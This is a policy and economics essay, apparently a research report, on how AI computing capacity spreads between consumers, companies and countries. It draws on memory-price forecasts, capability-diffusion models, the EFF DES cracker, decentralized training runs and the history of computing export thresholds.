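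Some signs suggest that the cycle could repeat. Memory prices are rising more slowly. GeekRadar reports that another research firm, TrendForce, thinks prices of flash and of the older DRAM in budget phones could start to fall in 2027, earlier than expected, partly because phone makers are ordering less. Counterpoint expects phone shipments to fall by 6% in 2027, about half the drop IDC expects, and then to grow by 6%. Manufacturers would still ship only 86 phones in 2028 for every 100 in 2025, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026). IDC's forecast implies 78.

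IDC's analysts think some of the change will last. Popal and Jeronimo (2026) wrote in February that memory prices were unlikely to return to their old level and that phones under $100 would become "permanently uneconomical". Ubrani and Reith (2026) were more cautious about PCs and tablets, writing in March that the era of bargain prices was over "for now". In December, analysts said PC sales would not rebound even if demand for AI cooled (Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*).

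The contracts are a good reason to take this view seriously. In past shortages, consumer electronics companies were among the largest buyers, and much of the new supply went to them. Gangwar reports that new capacity will now probably go to AI and servers first. The companies buying for AI and servers also have more money. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that hyperscalers will spend $770 billion on buildings and equipment this year, while IDC forecasts that smartphone spending worldwide will be about $638 billion.

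Forecasters have also repeatedly expected phones to recover too soon. In February, IDC (2026) forecast slight growth for 2027. The August figure for 2027 in this table is derived from the size of IDC's later forecast cut.

| IDC forecast made in 2026 | Change in phone shipments, 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | −12.9% | +1.9% | +5.2% |
| August | −16.7% | about −3% | – |
| December | −14.0% | −12.6% | +3.1% |

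These errors show how hard the shortage is to predict, and the next forecast could be wrong in the other direction. Nobody can tell from one year of high prices that they are permanent, especially in an industry that has often built too many factories. Memory will probably become cheaper once new factories open, though perhaps not until 2028 or later. Phones under $100 are less likely to return, because a manufacturer can earn more by using the same memory in a better phone.

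Cheaper memory alone would not restore consumers' share of computing capacity. Even without a shortage, phone capacity in the model above grows only 20% a year, while data center capacity grows 2.6-fold.

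## Who gains which capabilities as computing spreads?

Cheaper computing gives people with small budgets abilities that only large companies had a few years earlier, but it also gives large companies new ones. Small developers tend to catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling and to stay behind on tasks where the reward goes to whoever does best. Universities and most countries have fallen further behind the frontier, even though their own machines have improved.

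### The access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training an AI model as two conversions. An investment of i dollars buys a number of operations, b = f_h(i), which depends on the price-performance of hardware. Those operations produce a level of performance, p = f_a(b), which depends on the algorithms. Together, the two steps give

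p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both conversions improve over time. Training a program to recognize the objects in a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year.

Such improvements lower the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also let developers, including large spenders, get better performance from the same budget (the performance effect).

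Pilz, Heim and Brown consider three developers with different but constant budgets. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a training run, a smaller firm $1 million and an individual $1,000, and that training a model with some new capability would cost $300 million today. If hardware provides 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of 2.8, the cost falls by a factor of 3.9 a year.

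| Developer | Reaches the capability after | What the company's budget then buys, as a multiple of what the capability needs |
|---|---|---|
| Company ($100 million) | 0.8 years | 1 |
| Smaller firm ($1 million) | 4.2 years | 100 |
| Individual ($1,000) | 9.2 years | 100,000 |

The individual eventually gets the capability, but by then the company can afford a training run 100,000 times as large. If larger runs still produce useful new abilities, the company will have found them first.

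Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish performance, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word, from capabilities, such as writing working code. Performance improves smoothly, but a capability can appear abruptly, and the company that first develops a model with it may then be the only one with it for years.

The example makes three assumptions that are not true in practice: that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves.

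### Where small developers catch up

Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company that spends a thousand times as much on the problem today gains almost nothing. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this limit a performance ceiling. The leading company stops improving when it reaches the ceiling, while cheaper computing continues to bring others closer to it.

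Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models as a whole could converge in this way. They measure performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. For a model trained with C operations, they use the formula

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of training brings the loss below 1.7. The paper then compares a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from the improvements in hardware and algorithms assumed above. The table applies the paper's formula.

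| Year | Leader's spending | Loss, small developer | Loss, leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 1.74 | 1.70 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after just over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader ends up spending about 200 million times as much. Under an older estimate of how loss falls as computing increases, the gap peaks after about ten years.

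A small gap in loss can still matter a great deal. For example, little text involves arithmetic, so a model that learns to add improves its average prediction only slightly. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge this and are unsure whether their result holds for models that learn by trial and error rather than by imitating human text. In their data on actual models, the test scores of cheap models were approaching those of the best ones, but the comparison by model size was inconclusive.

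*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, makes the claim more precise. It proves that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap between the small developer and the leader eventually disappears. If the measure has no limit, the gap disappears only when performance rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing, which is extremely slow. For example, if performance rises by one point with every tenfold increase in computing, a leader whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year will indefinitely gain another 0.55 points a year on the small developer.

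The gap between two models can shrink on one measure and grow on another. Suppose a task has many steps, and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong.

| | Errors per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer, now | 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| Leader, now | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Small developer, later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
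| Leader, later | 0.001% | 99.99% | 69,315 steps |

Someone who needs help with ten-step tasks will soon hardly notice the difference between the two models, but it will become more noticeable every year to someone who wants to hand over a project that takes months. Chess is like the ten-step tasks. The best programs continue to improve, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion.

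### Where leaders stay ahead

Leading AI developers have increased their budgets. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite estimates that GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020 and that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million in 2023. If the leader's spending grows 3.57-fold a year and the cost of a given capability falls 3.9-fold a year, a developer with a fixed budget needs about 0.9 years longer to match each year's leading model than it needed to match the previous year's.

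OpenAI and Anthropic are adding computing capacity faster than the rest of the industry. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing capacity each year while the world's total roughly tripled. If both companies grew at that pace from a combined share of 20%, they would use about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this as a simple illustration and doubts that anyone could finance such growth for long.

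*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It uses a regression to separate the effect of training computation on exam-style test scores from the effects of release date and developer. Computation accounted for 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. The computation used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while the progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computation.

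They found a strong access effect below the frontier. Among major developers, the computation needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold in about two years, from 1.3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. An RTX 4090 gaming card running at its peak 16-bit speed would take 24 years to perform the original amount, but only about six months to perform the later one.

However, better algorithms may help large developers more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with older and newer methods and measured how much computation each needed. The most important advance, the transformer design behind today's chatbots, saved more computation in larger models. They estimate that algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 100 at very small scales, but about 3,400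 at the scale of a leading 2023 model.

The larger figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters. "Very small" here means about 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a gaming card can do in a minute, so the finding is compatible with the 50-fold saving that Mertens and colleagues found for much larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favored large scales but suggests that researchers who faced a lasting shortage of computing might find algorithms better suited to small scales.

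Companies also keep their best methods secret. OpenAI published the design and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4. Secrecy delays small developers, though Fogelson and colleagues point out that they still catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling, as long as some progress reaches them.

Even if model performance reaches a ceiling, a company can stay dominant for reasons that have little to do with its model. Pilz, Heim and Brown mention the lower costs of operating at a large scale and the difficulty of switching from a chatbot that is part of a customer's email and office software. A tiny advantage is also worth a lot in some markets, such as trading, where the fastest trader gets the profitable trade, and law, where the lawyer with the slightly better argument wins the case. The leader in these markets may collect most of the reward long after everyone's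 models have become very good.

### How open release changes the result

The individual in the example above waited more than eight years longer than the company. In practice, models that run on a good gaming PC trail frontier models by only 6 to 12 months on common tests, mostly because companies publish the weights of models they have paid to train.

An online service spreads capabilities even faster, but the company keeps control of the model. It gives up that control when it publishes the weights. Someone could also steal the weights, and Pilz, Heim and Brown expect competitors, governments and major terrorist groups to try.

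Releasing a model openly doesn't close the gap between the company that built it and everyone else, because the company can start training a better model before the release. But it means that how fast capabilities spread depends on a few companies' decisions as well as on the price of computing.

### The machine that broke DES

Encryption is an older test of these ideas. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to protect unclassified data, and many companies came to rely on it. Reading a DES message requires a key of 56 zeros and ones. There are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 72 quadrillion, and a computer that tries them all will eventually find the right one.

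In the 1990s American officials said that breaking encryption by brute force, or trying every possible key, was impractical. EFF's *Overview*, a chapter from a book by the civil liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation, reprints testimony that Congress heard in June 1997. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, said the bureau lacked the "brute force capability" to read encrypted messages in time to help in a kidnapping. William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency, said that 78,000 computers on the internet had taken 96 days to break one DES message, and that the same effort would have taken 7,000 years with a 64-bit key. The 7,000-year figure was a large exaggeration. A 64-bit key has 256 times as many possibilities as DES's 56-bit key, so with similar luck the search would have taken about 67 years.

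On June 8, 1998, Robert Litt of the Justice Department called it a myth that the government had supercomputers that could break any code. He said that decrypting a single message had taken 14,000 Pentium computers four months. Five weeks later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation took 56 hours to break a message encrypted with the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) puts the project's budget at about $210,000, with $80,000 for design and testing and $130,000 for parts. Fewer than ten people worked on it, none of them full-time. An ordinary PC controlled about 1,500 custom chips, which together tested up to 93 billion keys a second. The team was lucky to find the key after searching a quarter of the possibilities. An average search would take 4.5 days.

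The officials had based their estimates on general-purpose computers, which run DES more slowly than chips designed for it. In January 1999 EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs broke another message in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*. Together they tested 245 billion keys a second. If EFF's machine ran at its earlier speed, it tested about as many keys as 60,000 of the PCs combined.

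The access effect is clear here, since a small nonprofit gained an ability that officials had said even the FBI lacked. Wealthier organizations probably had it earlier. In 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener published a design for a machine that would cost about $1 million and find a key in 3.5 hours on average. In *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that it was reasonable to assume any country with an intelligence budget had built something similar. He offered no direct evidence, and agencies with such machines would have kept them secret.

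However, the spread of consumer computers was not what made DES unsafe. Anyone who judged the danger by what PCs could do would have greatly underestimated it, as the officials did.

Defenders also had an unusually strong advantage in this case, because each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's work and adds very little to the defender's. Triple-DES, which already existed, was far beyond the reach of any such machine. Replacing DES still took time, because between a third and half of encryption products on the market used it in late 1997.

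### Universities, companies and countries at the frontier

American universities regained access to the fastest computers in the 1980s but have fallen behind again in AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) compiles public information on the owners and locations of about 500 AI supercomputers.

| Share of AI supercomputer performance | 2019 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | under 40% | about 80% |
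| Governments and universities | about 60% | about 15% |
| Located in the United States | about 70% | about 75% |
| Located in China | about 20% | about 15% |

The performance of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the leading company machines. The most expensive government systems, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, while the hardware in xAI's Colossus cost about $7 billion.

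The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so small changes in it are weak evidence of real changes. China's share appears to have reached 40% in early 2022, for example, but that may only reflect which machines the researchers could find. The shift to companies is too large to be explained by gaps in the data. Companies disclose less about their machines than governments do, so the true shift may have been even greater.

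Universities now build few of the largest models too. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues cite a study by Besiroglu and others that found the academic share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Academics can rent AI chips, but renting more than a few thousand is usually too expensive, even for a short time. This also affects the public, because academics have often tested companies' claims independently. A university laboratory can study an open-weight model in detail, but it cannot repeat a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

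The gap between countries is just as wide. The US machines in the dataset had a combined capacity of 850,000 H100-equivalents, 17 times the European Union's. Britain, Germany and Japan, once prominent in supercomputing, now play only a small part. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted only 32 countries with AI data centers in 2025, about one in six.

People in the other countries can still rent chips abroad, use chatbots and download open-weight models. But they depend on foreign companies to serve them and on foreign governments to allow it. Building a data center would not remove that dependence, because the United States controls key parts of the chip supply and can block a country from buying the best chips.

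### Do scattered devices add up to a frontier machine?

Consumers together own more computing capacity than any company, and pooling their devices to compete has worked very well for some problems. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, so many people joined Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, that it reached about 2.4 exaflop/s by its own count. Summit, then first on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, had scored 0.149 exaflop/s. The comparison exaggerates Folding@home's lead because the project mostly used lower-precision numbers than the TOP500 test requires, but its capacity was still enormous.

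Protein simulations are well suited to volunteers' computers because each computer can work alone for hours and then send back a small result. Searching for a DES key is even easier to divide. Training a language model is much harder to divide because the computers have to keep combining their results throughout the training.

In a common method of training a model across many computers, each computer holds a copy of the model, trains it on different text and then shares its changes to the parameters. For a model with 8.6 billion parameters, the changes take up about 17 GB at 16 bits each, and sending them over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection takes about 23 minutes. If the computers shared their changes 100,000 times, sending the data would take more than four years.

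*Agora* (2026) describes a system for training a model across many people's computers. It divides the model into stages, so each computer stores only part of it and passes intermediate results to the next. The system compresses these results about 100-fold. In one run, 330 contributors' computers, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and a few of the organizers' machines trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Anyone could join, and the model learned almost as well as one trained in a single place, even though computers dropped out during training.

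Other groups have trained larger models over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) compares its own run with two others that admitted only approved participants.

| Model | Parameters | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience (unfinished when compared) | 40 billion | approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | anyone |
| Pluralis-8B (the *Agora* run) | 8.6 billion | anyone, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

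Covenant-72B performed about as well as some conventionally trained models of similar size. It is good evidence that ordinary internet links can support large training runs, but weaker evidence that home computers can. At 16 bits per parameter, the model alone takes up 144 GB, more than four times the memory of the best gaming graphics card.

These runs are still tiny compared with frontier runs. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the *Agora* run needed about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. About 19 H100s, running at a typical 40% of peak speed, could have completed it in the same 40 days. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, roughly 19,000 times as much as the *Agora* run.

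At that rate, it would take about 1.7 million such computers to match xAI's 2024 cluster of 100,000 H100s. That is less than 1% of the PCs with a graphics card, if the earlier estimate of 0.2 billion is roughly right. Enough hardware exists, but nobody has shown that the method works with thousands of times as many participants. Someone would also have to persuade the owners to join and pay for the electricity.

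Decentralized training is improving quickly, though. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) suggests that it may be further along than many researchers realize. The paper mentions an earlier run in which volunteers trained a model on consumer hardware in 22 days, which would have taken more than three months on a server with eight data-center chips.

When EFF announced its machine, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie observed that large internet collaborations cannot be concealed and so are useless for attacking real secret messages. For the same reason, no one could secretly train a dangerous model by recruiting large numbers of volunteers online.

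### Does the spread even out power or increase misuse?

The best evidence that the spread of computing evens out power comes from tasks that only need to meet a fixed standard. Once a free model translates reliably, a small business that needs translation gains little from a much more expensive one. Individuals and research groups also have more varied interests than companies, so they may find uses that no company would pursue. In 2023, some smaller language models already outperformed GPT-4 in specialties such as finance.

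A person who gets a good translation program gains no power over the company that made it. The company can still do longer projects, win contests against weaker models and run millions of copies at once. Computation explains most of the performance of the best models, so small developers are unlikely to catch up at the frontier soon, and they may never catch up in markets that reward the best system.

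Those who worry about misuse start from the same fixed standards. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that can guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Once a model can do that, the leader having a better one makes little difference. If computing keeps getting cheaper, many people will eventually be able to train or run such a model.

Pilz, Heim and Brown reply that the leaders' advantage can protect everyone else. A company with a stronger model can find weaknesses in software and help fix them before someone exploits them with a weaker model. Even near a performance ceiling, the company can use its larger supply of chips to run more copies of its model. Some harms also depend on how many targets an attacker can reach or how quickly, and a person with one gaming card has little computing power for that too.

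This reply is much more convincing for software than for biology. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day. Even an excellent model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model, and people would still have to test and manufacture any cure it found. For such cases, controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA may help more than a better model.

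People who fear concentrated power and people who fear widespread misuse may therefore both be right, but about different abilities. Abilities with a fixed standard, including some dangerous ones, will probably spread to nearly everyone with a suitable device, while large companies keep a lead in long and competitive tasks.

Views differ more sharply on the period when only a few developers have a new ability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson call this a "governance window", in which governments have few developers to supervise and those developers can study the risks. They also warn that a small group could use it to accumulate power. Publishing the model weights would reduce that danger but end the chance to prepare.

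The delay between frontier developers gaining a capability and consumers gaining it depends heavily on whether developers publish their models' weights. A person with $1,000 would be years behind the frontier if everyone had to train their own models, but with published weights, someone with a good gaming card is only months behind. A single cautious company cannot lengthen the delay, because consumers gain the capability when any developer with a comparable model publishes the weights.

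## Can rules based on computing thresholds keep up with consumer hardware?

Governments have used computing thresholds to decide which machines companies may export and, more recently, which AI models need extra oversight. A threshold is easy to write into a rule and fairly easy to check, but it goes out of date as computers improve. The United States had to raise its limit on supercomputer exports almost a thousandfold in ten years, mainly because ordinary computers kept reaching it. No home computer could perform enough computation to reach the thresholds for training AI models, but home computers can run capable models that took less computation to train.

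### The supercomputer limits

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies tried to keep advanced computers from communist countries, which could use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes and track submarines. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US Commerce and Defense Departments, describes how mass production undermined this policy. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer sold to those countries needed government approval. In January 1985 the Commerce Department exempted PCs such as the IBM PC-XT, because nobody could keep track of millions of small machines from factories around the world.

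Supercomputers remained under export control. From 1984 the United States coordinated its exports with Japan, the other main producer, using a list of about ten machines. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed instead to define a supercomputer as any computer faster than 160 million FLOP/s, the peak speed of the twelve-year-old Cray-1. In 1991 the two countries agreed on a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

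The MTOPS formula combined the speeds of a computer's processors and gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers. It depended only on hardware, so officials could calculate a rating without running a program. For the same reason, the rating was a poor guide to how well a machine would do a particular job.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the later limits. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. The table's first two figures are general definitions of a supercomputer, and the rest are limits for civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China and Russia.

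| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit doubled about once a year on average, roughly matching the growth in computing per dollar in Nordhaus's price record. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so an ordinary office PC was 30 to 60 times as fast as a machine that just met the 1992 definition of a supercomputer.

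### When can a government enforce a threshold?

Goodman and colleagues proposed that export controls on computers make sense only if some important military applications need a very fast computer, hostile countries are able to pursue those applications, and the government can control who gets the computers. A threshold is therefore enforceable only if it is above the performance of machines that are widely sold and easy to obtain. It should also be no higher than the performance those applications require. If widely sold machines can already run all of them, no useful threshold exists.

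A computer is hard to control when it is small, is old enough to have a second-hand market, or can be upgraded by its owner without the manufacturer's help. It is also hard to control when the manufacturer has sold many units, sells them through dealers, or offers a cheap basic version. Companies told Goodman and colleagues that they lose track of their machines somewhere between 200 and several thousand units.

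In mid-1995 the fastest computers that met this description included the Silicon Graphics Challenge. A customer could buy a small version under the limit for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then add processors until it exceeded the limit. Goodman and colleagues concluded that computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could not be controlled. They found a group of military research applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of battlefield applications at about 10,000, which left some room for a useful threshold. But they expected the level below which computers could not be controlled to reach 7,500 MTOPS by 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They recommended a review at least once a year.

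Military applications also become easier to run over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing they need. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, on a Cray rated at just 958 MTOPS.

The GAO, Congress's audit office, criticized the study in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) for giving no empirical evidence that computers below its threshold were uncontrollable and for not estimating what controlling them would cost. The study also did not assess what other countries could do with the machines, although this was part of its assignment. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, and their Japanese, German and British competitors were under similar controls, so China could not easily have bought equivalent machines elsewhere.

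Some of these criticisms are fair. Whether a computer is "uncontrollable" depends partly on how much effort a government is willing to put into controlling it, and the study's figures are less certain than they appear. But the US government did not follow the study consistently either. It set a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers in China and Russia, less than half the enforceable level given in the study, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it.

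Relaxing the controls also had drawbacks. Export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997, as companies took over deciding whether a customer was civilian or military. During this period, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine. A second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before.

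### A desktop computer and a games console

Apple began selling the Power Mac G4 in 1999. GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999) lists its 400 MHz processor at 2,469 MTOPS, above the limit of 2,000. President Clinton had announced in July that the limit would rise to 6,500, but by law part of the change had to wait until about 180 days after a report to Congress, as the Bureau of Export Administration (1999) explained. The G4 came out before the change had fully taken effect.

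Steve Jobs told the audience at the G4's launch that the government classified it as a supercomputer and that "we are prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations". Apple's television advertisement surrounded the computer with tanks and called Pentium PCs harmless, according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*. Neither claim was quite right. Apple could sell a G4 to a civilian in any of the 50 third-tier countries by notifying the Commerce Department, as long as no agency objected within ten days. Only military and other sensitive buyers needed a license from the start. A PC with one Pentium III was below the limit, at 1,710 MTOPS, but a PC with two exceeded it, at 3,177.

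Japan had a similar problem a few months later with Sony's PlayStation 2, under its own export law. The Los Angeles Times article *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* reports that officials thought the console's fast image processing could be useful for guiding missiles. Anyone exporting more than $472 worth of such goods needed a permit. A console cost $376, so a traveler taking two abroad without a permit risked up to five years in prison. Sony had already sold 1.4 million in Japan. *Loosened Controls* (Hong, 2000) reports that the trade ministry was simplifying the procedure within weeks.

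Under the test in "Building on the Basics", the PlayStation 2 was uncontrollable because it was small and cheap, and shops had sold far more than a few thousand of them.

### Clusters and a new unit

The limits also applied to individual machines, although people were increasingly connecting cheap computers into clusters like NASA's Beowulf. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reports that clusters of freely available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. A photograph in the report shows a cluster at a research center in India, a third-tier country. An analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Scientists at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, pointed out that a cluster is harder to operate than to build, because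 without a manufacturer's software its owners have to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, in line with an international agreement. The new formula counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits and multiplies their speed, in trillions per second, by 0.9 for vector processors, the type in a classic Cray, and by 0.3 for others. The first limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, equivalent to 2.5 trillion operations per second on non-vector processors.

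Critics told Congress that the change merely replaced one measure of speed with another, and the new limit, like the old one, needed raising. It went up in 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and the Bureau of Industry and Security raised it again in 2016.

### The RTX 4090 and the AI chip controls

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department scores each chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 4,992. At first a chip needed a license if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. Gaming cards don't have connections that fast, so the rule did not affect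 them.

Nvidia then sold Chinese customers a version of the A100 with slower connections between chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department responded by removing connection speed as a criterion, which extended the rule to the RTX 4090, a gaming card that cost about $1,600.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (data center, 2020) | 624 | 4,992 |
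| H100 (data center, 2022) | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| RTX 4090 (gaming, 2022) | 661 | 5,285 |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming, for China, 2023) | 588 | 4,707 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming, 2025) | 838 | 6,704 |
| RTX 5090 D (gaming, for China, 2025) | 594 | 4,750 |

The 2023 rule treated gaming cards more leniently than data-center chips. Cards that scored below 4,800 were exempt if their makers did not design or market them for data centers. For a faster card, the seller could notify the government 25 days in advance and wait to hear whether it needed a license, much as Apple could with the G4. Nvidia chose to make slower cards for China instead. The RTX 4090 D has 11% fewer processor cores than the RTX 4090 and scores 2% below the limit.

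An RTX 4090 is about as hard to control as the PlayStation 2 was. It fits in a backpack, shops all over the world sold it, and owners can resell it to anyone. Chinese workshops have rebuilt these cards to fit into servers, sometimes doubling their memory to 48 GB. Restrictions still make it more expensive and difficult for a buyer in a restricted country to get thousands of them, which is some benefit to the United States. But a card with 24 GB of memory and no fast connections to other cards is a poor substitute for an H100 in frontier training, so restricting it achieves less than you would expect from its computing score.

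Whether a consumer card exceeds a threshold depends heavily on the unit the rule uses. The RTX 4090 performs about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second. If it counts as an ordinary processor, that is 0.39 weighted teraflops, about half of the 2006 supercomputer limit, even though the card exceeds the limit in another American export rule.

The United States has changed its policy on chip exports to China several times since 2023. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing license applications case by case, subject to conditions, for chips with a total processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The department could then approve the H200, a data-center chip with three times the score of the RTX 4090.

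### Thresholds for training AI models

A second kind of rule applies to AI models and the companies that train them. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risks". Its developer must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A California law on safety and transparency, in effect since January 2026, uses the same threshold, and its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York has passed a similar law.

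An RTX 4090 running at its peak 16-bit speed would take about 19,000 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. These thresholds will therefore not apply to ordinary people by accident, which nearly happened with the supercomputer limits. But they will apply to many more models as companies build larger data centers.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of models above a given training compute threshold in future years. Epoch AI first estimates each year's largest training run from investment, the price-performance of chips and the length of training. It then uses data on past models to estimate how compute is usually distributed between the largest run and smaller ones, draws a simulated set of models from that distribution, and counts those above the threshold. The first model Epoch AI knew of that was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok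 3, from February 2025.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | New models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 | 56 |

Epoch AI's counts include only notable models, such as those that are widely used or set a record, so they leave out few models near the frontier but many far below it. When Epoch AI made the projection, at least 324 models had probably passed 10²³ FLOP, and it considered only 156 of them notable. Epoch AI also treats DeepSeek R1 and the model it was built from as one model, whereas a regulator might count every version.

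In the median scenario, the computation used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. A threshold that only the largest run can reach today would have to rise about tenfold in 18 months, and about a hundredfold in three years, to still cover only the largest run.

### Capable models below the line

Models that run on consumer hardware can fall below the thresholds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a high-end laptop, took an estimated 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about half the European threshold of 10²⁵. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, a developer would have to train a 27-billion-parameter model on about 62 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not counting any later training. Reaching the American threshold with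 a model of that size would take more than 600 trillion tokens.

A computing threshold therefore tends to cover the first model with some dangerous ability but not the smaller models that acquire it later. Models that run on gaming cards trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months on common tests, so the rule may give governments only about that much time, though even that is valuable. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, but the developer knows roughly how much computation the training will use, so with a threshold it can know in advance to prepare for testing.

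The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. It would need to designate an open-weight model before its release.

### Repairing the thresholds

The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold regularly. California's law requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. Goodman and colleagues suggested the same interval for supercomputers. The European Commission can also change its threshold.

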